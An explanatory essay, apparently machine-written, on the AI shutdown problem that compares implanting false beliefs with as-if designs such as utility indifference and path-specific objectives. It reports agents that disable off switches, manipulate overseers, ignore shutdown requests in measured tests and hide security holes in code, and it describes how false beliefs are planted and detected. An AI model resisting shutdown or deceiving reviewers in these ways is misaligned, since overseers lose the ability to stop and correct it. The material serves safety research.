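# Counterfactual planning and path-specific objectives as alternatives to giving an AI false beliefs

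## The shutdown problem and the ways to make an agent disregard its off switch

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful artificial agent that stops on command and does not try to prevent the command. An agent here is a system that chooses its actions to achieve a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a language model working through a programming task on its own. Its overseers are the people who may stop it or change its goal. An agent cannot pursue its goal after it is shut down, so most goals give it a reason to keep its off switch from working.

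One remedy, called a false-belief design, is to make the agent believe something false, such as that nobody will ever press the switch. The alternative is an as-if design, in which the agent's predictions stay accurate and only its rule for choosing actions ignores the switch. Both can leave an agent with nothing to gain from attacking the switch. Whether they work equally well once the agent can rewrite its own code or build other agents depends on what one wants from the agent.

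### Why an agent resists

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the standard form of the argument, building on work by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. In most situations, the future scores higher on U if something keeps steering it towards high U, and the agent itself is the obvious candidate. The agent therefore has a reason to keep running and to keep its goal, even without a fear of death. This is true even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, U*, because changing from U to U* still scores badly on U. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

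The argument applies only to an agent that knows about its off switch and can influence whether it gets used. Thornley points out that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, meets neither condition, so people can switch it off whenever they like. A more capable agent might disable the switch, make promises or threats, or copy itself to other servers. False beliefs are appealing partly because they would keep a capable agent as ignorant as MuZero of one fact, that it has an off switch.

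We can calculate the incentive in a small example. An agent runs for four steps and normally earns 10 points per step. After step 1, its overseers press the shutdown button with probability 1/2. If the button works, pressing it prevents steps 2 to 4. At step 1, the agent can Work, which earns 10 points at that step, Disable the button, which earns nothing at that step, or Invest, which also earns nothing at that step but raises its earnings to 15 points for each later step in which it runs.

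| Action at step 1 | Points now | Points in steps 2 to 4, if running | Chance of running | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 30 | 1/2 | 25 |
| Disable | 0 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Invest | 0 | 45 | 1/2 | 22.5 |

A factual planner is an agent that chooses by its most accurate prediction of what its actions will cause. Here it disables the button, because doing so gives up 10 points of work but removes a one-in-two chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 15. If the probability of a press is 1/3, all three actions are expected to earn 30 points. Below that probability the agent invests, and above it the agent disables the button, so it resists its overseers exactly when they are fairly likely to step in.

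Thornley proved that this kind of trade extends beyond one payoff table. His Third Theorem concerns agents that are at least minimally patient, meaning that in at least one case they give up some reward now for more later. Given some further conditions on their preferences, such agents will sometimes accept a loss at an early step to control the button at a later one, and the more patient they are, the larger the loss they will accept.

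Thornley's Second Theorem shows why it is difficult to train an agent that doesn't mind how long it runs. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and can have a short run or a long run and find anywhere from 0 to 5 facts in either. Within runs of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer, since it would otherwise be useless. Suppose also that its preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available, and are complete, so that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Then it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run with a long run, and any of these preferences could give it a reason to tamper with the shutdown button.

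Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that arguments of this kind establish less than people take them to. A real agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and self-preservation may serve one of them without serving the whole set. He adds that an agent that cares about consequences should treat a request to stop as evidence that continuing may do serious damage, and may then prefer to stop.

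Both points are fair, and they bear on two assumptions in the example, that the agent values only points and that it learns nothing from a press about whether the points are worth having. An agent that also had a strong enough wish to do as its overseers ask would leave the button alone. But its designers would then have already instilled the goal they wanted, and they need the switch most when they have not. Thorstad's answer is that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That may be true, but it is a claim about what training produces, and a designer who does not want to rely on it still has to deal with the incentive in the table.

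Present-day AI systems mostly stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recorded sessions of AI agents at work and measured how models responded. It ran 63,000 such tests on seven models and gave them a tool for checking the request's signature, so that they could tell a genuine order from a forged one. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in 1.4% on recorded sessions of real developers, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, where the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7%. In the developer sessions, about three in five failures came after the tool had confirmed the request was genuine.

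The reasons the models gave fit the theory only in part. Depending on the task set, they explained between 12% and 26% of their failures by saying that the task comes first. On Terminal-Bench the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, and on SWE-bench the models gave no explanation for just over half of the failures. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish motives. Simply obeying every request would not solve the problem either, because requests can be faked. In runs without the signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests that experimenters had planted in the files it was reading. All of these tests measure the response to a request that has already arrived, so they are weak evidence about what an agent that plans several steps ahead would do to its off switch beforehand.

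### What designers ask for

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with outside correction, which requires at least four things. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself, so it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

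For the narrower case of a shutdown button they turned this into five requirements on the agent's utility function:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
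5. Otherwise the agent pursues its normal goal.

The third requirement matters when one tries to satisfy the second by rewarding the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues showed that the agent will make sacrifices to prevent a button press if the reward is too small, and to cause one if it is too large. An agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

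They also explain why the list is about the agent's reasons rather than its conduct. A designer could leave the incentive in place and add penalties for specific acts, such as deception or blocking the button. The agent would then have a reason to search for effective methods that the penalties don't cover. Even if the search fails, they argue, the designers have built a system that looks for ways around them, and the designers should have built one that never runs the search. False-belief and as-if designs both try to meet this standard by removing the incentive itself.

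Thornley's shorter version calls for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He notes that this is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers repairing the button, accepting modification, and continuing to do both while creating sub-agents or self-modifying.

Thorstad starts from Thornley's wording and makes three changes. He ties the requirements to particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may differ between situations. He refers to a request instead of a button, because overseers have other ways to give the order. He also drops the ban on causing a request, because he sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe. His version requires the agent to shut down on request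 in the specified circumstances, not to try to prevent such requests, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Because his interest is in existential risk, he focuses on circumstances where carrying on would end in an existential catastrophe. He does not address repair and preservation, which he considers outside his scope.

The shorter lists are enough for a one-off decision, but an agent that can change itself could meet every item on them and then switch to new code that has no button. Accounts from the tradition that posed the problem therefore also require the agent to preserve the button. *Utility indifference*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, lists as its first condition that the AI wants to preserve the button and the behaviour attached to it, even if it can self-modify. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints a later explanation from the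 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, asks for an agent that leaves the switching code alone when it has access to it and installs the same button on any robots it builds.

None of these lists defines shutdown. The meaning is clear enough for a program on one computer, but Soares and colleagues ask what it means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Abandoning the controls of every crane at once could injure people, while dismantling the site safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

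### Drawing the incentive

Arithmetic is enough to work out a case with three options. For more complex cases, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects with marked nodes for the agent's decisions and reward. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw decisions as rectangles, utilities (quantities the agent maximises) as octagons, and everything else as circles or rounded boxes. An arrow means that one thing directly influences another, and the arrows never form a loop.

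The example needs four nodes. Action is the agent's decision at step 1. Judgement is whether the overseers want to stop it. Press is whether they press a button that still works. Score is the total number of points. The arrows are:

- Judgement → Press
- Action → Press
- Press → Score
- Action → Score

The arrow from Action to Press exists because disabling the button rules out a working press. The arrow from Action to Score represents the action's other effects on the score, such as the 10 points for working at step 1 and the higher rewards that follow an investment.

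An intervention, written do(X = x), forces the variable X to take the value x. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which an intervention replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. X then no longer depends on the variables that usually influence it, but variables downstream of X respond as usual. This is different from learning that X equals x. In a textbook case that the 2019 paper repeats, burglars and small earthquakes both set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. Someone who hears the alarm should think a burglary more likely, whereas someone who sets it off by hand should expect the call but has learnt nothing about burglars. In the shutdown example, do(Press = no) gives a model in which the button is not pressed,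 whatever the agent does and whatever the overseers want. The intervention changes only the model, and the real button works as before.

Everitt and colleagues use interventions to define a control incentive (in full, an instrumental control incentive). An agent has a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, E[U] differs from E[U_{X_d}] for some other decision d. Here U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X behaved as it would have under d, with everything else about the policy unchanged.

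In the example, the optimal action is Disable, with an expected score of 30. If Press behaved as it would have under Work, but the rest of Disable stayed the same, the agent would get nothing at step 1 and then 30 points with probability 1/2, for an expected score of 15. So the agent has a control incentive on Press, because controlling it raises the expected score by 15 points.

Their main result on control is that a diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, so such incentives can be read off the diagram. The path is necessary because the agent cannot affect X without a path from the decision to X, and X cannot affect the score without a path from X to the utility. To prove the other direction, they construct, for any diagram that has the path, a set of numbers under which the incentive is real.

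Action → Press → Score is such a path. The agent would do better if it could set the overseers' judgement, since a favourable judgement means no press, but no arrow leads from Action to Judgement. If the agent had a fourth option, talking the overseers out of pressing the switch, the diagram would need that arrow, and the agent could then have an incentive to manipulate them. A diagram can therefore miss an incentive if it leaves out something the agent can do.

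The rule also doesn't measure how strong a control incentive is, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If the press probability is 1/4, the example has the same diagram and the agent still has a control incentive on Press. Yet it invests, for an expected 33.75 points, because disabling the button would lose more points than it gains. The rule is more useful for showing that a control incentive is absent. If there is no path, there is no control incentive, whatever the numbers are, so designers try to cut the path.

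### Where to put the disregard, and what it must achieve

A designer who wants the agent to choose as if the button did not matter can change the agent's beliefs, its planning model, or its objective. Changing its beliefs means making it expect that no one will press the button. In counterfactual planning, the agent keeps an accurate model of the world but works out its best action in a second, deliberately altered model. Under a path-specific objective, the agent plans with an accurate model, but its score counts only the effects of its action that travel along permitted causal paths, which here would exclude Action → Press → Score.

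It is disputed how much it matters whether an agent believes a false assumption or only acts as if it were true. The institute's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* dismisses one unnamed "clever idea" for balancing the agent's interests as isomorphic to a belief that nobody can ever press the button, which would lead to the same bad behaviour. If that held for every as-if design, the distinction would make no practical difference.

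For any such design, we have to ask whether the agent lacks a reason to attack the switch and, separately, whether it has a reason to keep the switch working. An answer to one question is easy to mistake for an answer to both.

Suppose the agent in the example is indifferent to the button, meaning that its expected score no longer depends on whether anyone presses it. The agent will not give up 10 points to disable the button, because doing so would no longer raise its expected score. For the same reason, it will not give up 1 point to fix a loose wire in the button. And if it can earn one extra point by rewriting its own code, it will do so even if the new version happens to leave out the lines that react to the button. In both cases, the overseers lose their off switch even though the agent never set out to disable it.

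The path rule does not catch this. Everitt and colleagues state that control incentives leave out side effects, in which every optimal policy may change X in the same way even though X has no influence on the utility.

Soares and colleagues proved a version of the point for agents with a balancing term, a term added to the utility so that the agent expects to lose nothing by being shut down. In their example, an agent writes the control software for a fleet of construction machines. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. But if an alternative is better for the agent's normal goal by ε and worse for shutdown by δ, the agent takes the alternative, however small ε is and however large δ is. It would leave out the safe halt to save a few seconds of programming time.

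Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the same gap in their diagram of the shutdown problem. The diagram runs from a first decision, to the human's request, to a second decision, to shutdown, to the human's utility. Shutdown, which includes shutting down any sub-agents, has its own node, separate from the decision to obey. An agent may therefore decide to obey and still fail to shut down, because its first decision created sub-agents that don't take orders. They conclude that indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the request but need not give it any reason to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown. A variant called causal indifference, which they class as a path-specific objective, also gives the agent no reason to attack the switch, but they find that it does make the agent prepare for a shutdown request and avoid building sub-agents that would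 ignore one.

It is unsettled how much effort an agent should put into preserving its off switch. Soares and colleagues see a tension between their fourth and fifth requirements, since preserving shutdown takes time away from the normal goal. They note that an agent that put preserving its switch above everything else would also be flawed, because it could use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still be shut down.

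## Installing a false belief and how it fails

An agent that is sure nobody can stop it has no reason to attack its off switch. Suppose the agent in the four-step example believes that pressing its button would do nothing. It then expects to run through all four steps whatever it does at step 1, and its estimates differ from the true ones.

| Action at step 1 | Total the agent expects | True expected total |
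|---|---|---|
| Work | 40 | 25 |
| Disable | 30 | 30 |
| Invest | 45 | 22.5 |

Disabling the button now looks like a waste of 10 points, so the agent leaves it alone, as intended. But the agent also invests, which is its worst option by the true figures. On average, investing scores 2.5 points less than working, and the gap grows as a press becomes more likely. If the overseers press the button nine times in ten, working is worth 13 points and investing only 4.5. A warehouse robot with the same false belief would start long jobs that it will probably never finish, and would see no point in leaving notes for whoever takes over.

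### How quickly evidence wears the belief down

The simplest way to install the belief is through the agent's prior, the probability it assigns to a claim before seeing any evidence. Suppose a designer sets the prior odds that the button works at one to a million. At each observation, an agent that follows Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation is if the button works than if it doesn't. Some ordinary observations have large ratios. For example, the agent might see an identical robot freeze just as a person presses its button, or read the maintenance record of a successful button test. Suppose each is 1,000 times more likely if the button works.

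Let p be the agent's current probability that the button works. The overseers press it half the time, so the agent expects to keep running with probability 1 − p/2. Work is worth 10 + 30(1 − p/2), or 40 − 15p. Invest is worth 45(1 − p/2), or 45 − 22.5p, and Disable is still worth 30.

| Observations so far | Odds that the button works | Work | Disable | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 40.0 | 30 | 45.0 |
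| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 40.0 | 30 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 32.5 | 30 | 33.75 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 25.0 | 30 | 22.5 |

After two observations, the agent thinks the button is as likely to work as not. Work is then worth 32.5 points, still more than Disable at 30, and Invest is worth more than either. A third observation lowers Work to about 25 points, and the agent disables the button. The agent switches to Disable at p = 2/3, where the chance that a press works is one in three. The factual planner switches at the same probability.

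The agent invests in all of the first three rows of the table, so overseers who watch only its behavior would see no sign that the belief was weakening until the agent went for the button.

A smaller prior helps only a little. If the prior is 1,000 times smaller, the agent needs just one more observation of this strength to overturn it, so eleven observations overturn even a prior of one in 10³⁰. Weaker evidence also adds up, and 21 observations that are each only twice as likely if the button works will overturn the one-in-a-million prior. These figures assume that the observations are independent, so a hundred copies of one maintenance record count as one observation. But a more capable agent will see more of the world and draw more from what it sees, so the belief will probably fail soonest in the most capable agents, where it is most needed.

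### A prior of exactly zero

A designer could stop the erosion by setting the prior to zero, because zero odds stay at zero whatever one multiplies them by. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

P(works | E) = P(E | works) × P(works) / P(E)

where E is the new evidence. If P(works) is zero, the top line is zero, and the answer is zero as long as E had some chance of happening.

The update rule fails when the agent sees evidence E that could occur only if the button works. Under the agent's beliefs, P(E) is then also zero, so the rule involves dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. The rule therefore no longer determines what the agent should believe about the button or anything else. Depending on how the code was written, the agent might crash, keep its old beliefs, or produce nonsense. This could easily happen during a shutdown. If stopping safely takes hours, as it might on a building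 site, the agent will spend those hours observing effects of the button that it considers impossible.

Most evidence has more than one possible explanation, however remote, so a true zero-over-zero will be rare. Usually the agent changes its mind about something else. Suppose it begins with odds of 1 to 999 that its cameras are unreliable, and that seeing a twin robot freeze at a button press is 1,000 times more likely with bad cameras than by coincidence. After seeing this once, the agent thinks its cameras are about as likely to be unreliable as not. After seeing it twice, it is about 99.9% sure they are unreliable. The agent should have learned about the button, but it has learned to distrust its cameras instead, and it will take that belief into every other job.

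Writing the falsehood into the agent's world model has much the same effect. A designer can build part of the model by hand, including a rule that pressing the button changes nothing, and let the agent learn the rest. The agent will then fit the rest of the model around the error. Suppose its records show that it stops about half of the time when someone walks up to the control panel. It cannot attribute the stops to the button, so it may conclude that people near the panel cause breakdowns. If it can lock the panel room by giving up one step's work, locking the room is worth 30 points and working is worth 25, the same values as for the factual planner. The agent then has a reason to keep people away from the button even though it believes the button does nothing.

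Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a related weakness in value-learning systems, which try to learn what people want. Such a system has an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction if the instruction carries information about which actions are valuable. In Carey's scenarios, errors in the programmer-written reward function removed this incentive. The result is a reason to doubt that a designer can put a falsehood into one part of an agent and rely on the other parts to behave well, although a false rule about the button is a different, deliberate sort of error.

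### Keeping the evidence away

A designer could control what the agent sees instead of fixing its conclusions, by removing every sign of a working off switch from its training data and sensor feeds. The agent would then infer the false belief from a biased sample. While the filter works, the agent receives none of the observations in the erosion table, but if three of that strength get through, they are enough to undo a one-in-a-million prior.

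The filter would need to catch indirect signs as well as plain statements. A jump in the clock after a restart is evidence of a shutdown, and so is the absence of a robot that was on the warehouse floor yesterday. The method also depends on the agent not knowing about the filter. An agent that knows about it can't treat the absence of reports about working buttons as evidence that the buttons don't work, because the filter would remove those reports anyway. It then falls back on its prior, and if careful people built it, it should expect to have an off switch.

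### Fine-tuning a language model on invented documents

Developers can tell a language model a falsehood in its prompt, try to edit the part of the network that stores a fact, or train the model further on text in which the falsehood is true. The last method, synthetic document fine-tuning, has the best results so far. Developers need such methods because they can't set a language model's prior directly, and the model has no labelled entry for its off switch.

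*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, developed mainly at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers start with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true and reduce it to a set of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists the kinds of document that might mention it, plans particular documents, writes them, and revises them for realism and consistency. The researchers then train the target model on these documents as though they were ordinary internet text. In the main experiments, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents.

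One use they propose, similar to the shutdown case, is to give a misaligned model false beliefs about a laboratory's security and monitoring so that people can control it more easily. They point out that the model doesn't need to hold these beliefs firmly, because making it less certain is enough. The same is true in the four-step example, where the agent leaves its button alone whenever it puts the chance that the button works below two in three.

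Most of the experiments concern cakes, gravity and news events, so they bear on whether implanted beliefs in general can last. Wang and colleagues tested for belief with multiple-choice and open questions. Their hardest test showed the model both the true and the false account and asked it to reason about which was more likely. The models adopted a wide range of false claims, but scores on the hardest test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve a physics problem, but identified it as false when shown both accounts.

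In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on 24 false facts, most of them implanted one at a time into the open-weights model Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from invented events to what they call egregious falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law. The invented events were set after the model's training data ended, so it had no grounds to doubt them. For prompting, they wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model and kept the most effective. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights. For fine-tuning, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

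The first test was whether the model would use a fact without a reminder. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, ought to put the higher number into code for a smart oven. It should also allow for faster wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and fine-tuned models mostly did this, except with the egregious falsehoods, while edited models mostly did not. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports rates on practical tasks of nearly 100% for fine-tuning with plausible facts and about 25% for editing.

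False beliefs installed by fine-tuning withstood challenge better than those installed by prompting. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The fine-tuned models mostly kept the false belief, while belief dropped sharply in the prompted ones. The fine-tuned models also kept it through four turns of debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out contradictions, and they often tried to persuade Claude. Longer reasoning had little effect either. With six facts implanted in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, belief stayed roughly level up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model only repeated itself.

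That last result offers limited reassurance, because 1,200 tokens allow little reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives reasoning models no incentive to criticise deeply held beliefs. An agent that plans around its off switch would have that incentive.

### Whether the model knows better

A model might learn to answer as if the implanted facts were true without believing them. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to sort true statements from false ones. Probes trained only on general knowledge mostly classed the implanted facts as true and the real facts they had replaced as false.

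A stricter probe did much better at catching the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then looked for any single direction in the model's activity that separated true from false, training each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and testing it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the invented events from after the training data ended and three of the five from shortly before.

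If a probe can tell planted beliefs from others, that doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the planted ones. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text does, and the probe may have picked up on that. But Slocum and colleagues concede that a capable enough model with information about the technique could use the same traces to identify its planted beliefs.

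The false belief that an off switch does not work is more plausible when it concerns one particular switch. "No AI system can be switched off" contradicts much of what a language model has read, as the inverse cube law does, while "The switch on this particular installation is dead" is consistent with its training data and looks more like the recent events that went undetected. A designer would want the second version, but it is also the one the agent can check for itself once it is at work. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent that regularly takes in outside information may gradually correct its false beliefs, a possibility they had not thoroughly tested.

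*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a way to implant false beliefs without a separate training run for each, but leaves this problem open. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tags, and tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

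The beliefs gave way more easily under pressure than those instilled by separate training runs. A further round of training rewarded the model for never mentioning the tags, but Sutradhar and Roger admit that this may have taught it to keep quiet about them without deepening its beliefs. They also do not claim that the model believes what it is told about its own situation, such as that its off switch is dead. For facts of this kind they measured only behaviour, which cannot distinguish a model that believes what it is told from one that goes along with it. In early trials that used the tags to change whether a model thought it was being tested, the tags did not clearly work better than the same words in an ordinary system prompt.

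All of these results depend on what one counts as belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates part of Wang and colleagues' work, argues that the measures are the core problem, because language models have a loose collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that one could check. That seems right for an off switch, and it suggests testing only what the designer needs to know, which is whether the model will leave the switch alone during long, unsupervised work. The model's answers to questions about the switch are poor evidence of that.

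### From reciting a fact to acting on it

Højmark and Scheurer (2026) often found that a model could state an implanted fact when asked for it but ignored it in the middle of a task. Their report, *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describes the method's use at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

Leaving ordinary web text out of the training mix made the model more likely to use the implanted fact, but Slocum and colleagues found that a fact implanted this way can be easier to recognise as false. A designer therefore has to trade off how strongly the belief guides the agent against how well it avoids detection. Writing documents closer to the intended task also helped, though for an off switch the designer would have to predict the tasks in which the agent might think of attacking the switch.

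Wang and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. They instructed a model to hide security holes in the code it wrote, and implanted the belief that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment telling them to ignore it. The model sometimes added such comments, which would have exposed what it was doing, but on the side-by-side test it almost always recognised the claim as false. So a false belief can influence a model that would reject it on reflection. This is encouraging for a designer who needs only a small change in behaviour, but it's a weak basis for safety in an agent that reflects on its plans. In this experiment, a plain statement in the system prompt also worked.

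Implanting a false belief can also damage other beliefs, much as the zero prior did. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters extended its false beliefs to related questions, but its beliefs also changed on control questions where they should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept the control beliefs more reliably but did not always extend the false ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real. Models each trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart, although their scores on three standard capability tests barely changed. The model trained on many tagged facts kept most of its ability to tell the groups apart.

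Højmark and Scheurer saw cruder damage. Between 2% and 10% of responses from the open-weights model gpt-oss-120b could trail off into gibberish, though Kimi K2.5 produced almost none. Some of their models also scored lower on general benchmarks. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the collection of invented documents. A model that noticed such a pattern would have a good clue to which documents were fake.

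Developers normally keep training a model, so an implanted belief would also have to survive later training. The encouraging evidence concerns values rather than beliefs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents about compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on example instructions and answers, and the effect held up better under later fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the rules their developer wanted them to follow, before the usual training in good behaviour. Models that then received identical training could end up with different values, depending on the rules in the documents.

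Both results suggest that training on documents has lasting effects. But neither involves a falsehood that later data might contradict, and the model may still retain the true fact. Wang and colleagues note that many techniques for removing knowledge from a model leave it in the weights, where a little more training can recover it. For future work, they propose a harder test, which is to train the model to distinguish its planted beliefs from its real ones and see whether it succeeds.

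### The case for the method and the objection from trust

The best argument for a false belief is that it needs no change to the planner. The designer alters one input, and an agent that is good at pursuing its goal will then behave as intended. This matters for language models, because nobody can identify a separate planning component in them to redesign. The belief need not be perfect either, given the two-in-three threshold in the example. There is also some evidence that the method doesn't weaken as models improve. Wang and colleagues implanted egregious falsehoods in three Claude models of increasing capability and found that the overall level of belief stayed about the same. The method may be adequate for a short experiment with a model that sees little of the outside world.

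Wang and colleagues are cautious about using the technique more widely. They report that current models often express discomfort at being taught false things, and they leave open whether models have preferences that deserve moral weight. Their practical objection is that if models come to expect people to routinely tamper with their beliefs, they may trust people less in general, which would make it harder for developers to convince them of something true.

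The objection is especially strong for an off switch, because an order to stop is itself a message from the overseers. Some models in Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests already gave suspicion of the request as their reason for not stopping. An agent that has caught its overseers in a lie about shutdown has better grounds for that suspicion, and it has also learned that they expected it to resist.

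As a partial remedy for models in wide use, Wang and colleagues suggest telling the model that it has had this kind of training, without saying which facts are false, and announcing the decision publicly. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that plausible beliefs could survive such a warning in the models they tested. The approach would work less well on an agent that reasons about its position, because an agent that knows its developers have planted a falsehood, and that developers worry about off switches, can make a good guess at what the falsehood is about.

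A developer can be fully open about the documents when they make no false claims. In the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, which concerns synthetic stories meant to give models good values, one commenter sees no need to lie to the model and would tell it that the stories are synthetic. However, if a developer told an agent that the documents describing an off switch as not working were synthetic, the agent would have strong evidence that the switch works.

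## How acting as if differs from believing

An agent with an as-if design may read the maintenance records, watch other robots stop, and correctly conclude that its own stop button works, but it still plans as though nobody will press it. A sceptic might object that this amounts to a false belief, because two agents that always make the same choices are equally safe or unsafe. The objection is partly right, and we can use arithmetic to show how far it holds.

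### Trading probability against utility

Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility, so changing a probability can often have the same effect as changing a utility. Suppose a robot gives up 5 points to carry a spare battery. It may believe that its battery has a 1 in 10 chance of failing and that a failure would mean losing 60 points, or that the chance is 3 in 10 and the loss would be 20 points. The expected loss is 6 points either way, so we can't tell from the robot's choice which it believes.

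Different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead an agent to make the same choices. Let P(s) be the probability of a state s and U(a, s) the utility of taking action a in it. If we multiply each P(s) by some positive number k(s), rescale the results so that they add up to one, and divide each U(a, s) by the same k(s), the expected utility of every action changes by the same factor. The agent therefore ranks its actions as before, and observing more of its choices among the same outcomes won't show which probabilities it believes.

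An agent that believes nobody will ever press the button gives no weight to states where it is pressed. A designer can get the same effect by changing the agent's utilities so that every pressed state is worth the same, whatever the agent did beforehand. Those states then add the same constant to the value of every option, so they don't affect which one the agent chooses. In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one contributor accepts that altering the probabilities has the same effect as altering the utilities, and objects only that altering the probabilities makes the AI believe impossible things.

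The copy works only if the agent cannot change the chance of a press, and an agent that can disable its button obviously can.

### Why a flat payoff fails

If the agent in the four-step example instead scores a fixed total of c points when its overseers stop it, working is worth 20 + c/2, investing is worth 22.5 + c/2, and disabling the button is still worth 30. If c is below 15, the agent disables the button. If the agent can also provoke the overseers into pressing the button for certain, say by driving at a wall, that option is worth c, which beats investing once c is above 45.

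Soares and colleagues give a general formula for the lower limit, which compares a manipulative action with an ordinary one. The agent prefers the manipulative action whenever the payoff for being stopped is below v − qχ/δ. Here v is the manipulative action's value if nobody presses, χ is the value it gives up compared with the ordinary action, δ is how much the manipulative action raises the chance of no press, and q is the chance of no press under the ordinary action. For disabling compared with investing, the limit is 30 − (1/2 × 15)/(1/2), or 15.

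Any payoff between 15 and 45 would work here, but only because the agent loses a lot by interfering. If it could disable the button or provoke a press while losing almost nothing, the only safe payoff would be very close to 45, the most it can earn without a press. Soares and colleagues point out that, in their simplest model, setting the payoff at this maximum removes the incentive to interfere.

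A flat payoff for being stopped fails when the agent learns something about its prospects. Suppose an agent that has invested finds out, before any button press, whether demand is high or low. If it isn't stopped, its total would be 60 points when demand is high and 30 when demand is low, which still average 45. If the agent gets 45 points for being stopped in either case, it would give up as much as 15 points to avoid being stopped when demand is high, and as much as 15 to get itself stopped when demand is low.

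### The balancing term

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a payoff that moves with the agent's prospects, an approach known as utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent has a normal utility U_N and a shutdown utility U_S, which rewards stopping properly. If nobody presses the button, it receives U_N. If someone does, it receives U_S plus a balancing term that depends on its earlier action a:

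B(a) = E[U_N | a, no press] − E[U_S | a, press]

The agent's expected utility is then

P(no press | a) × E[U_N | a, no press] + P(press | a) × (E[U_S | a, press] + B(a))

The E[U_S | a, press] in the last bracket cancels against the one inside B(a), which leaves E[U_N | a, no press]. Both probabilities now multiply the same quantity, and since they add up to one, the whole expression reduces to

E[U_N | a, no press]

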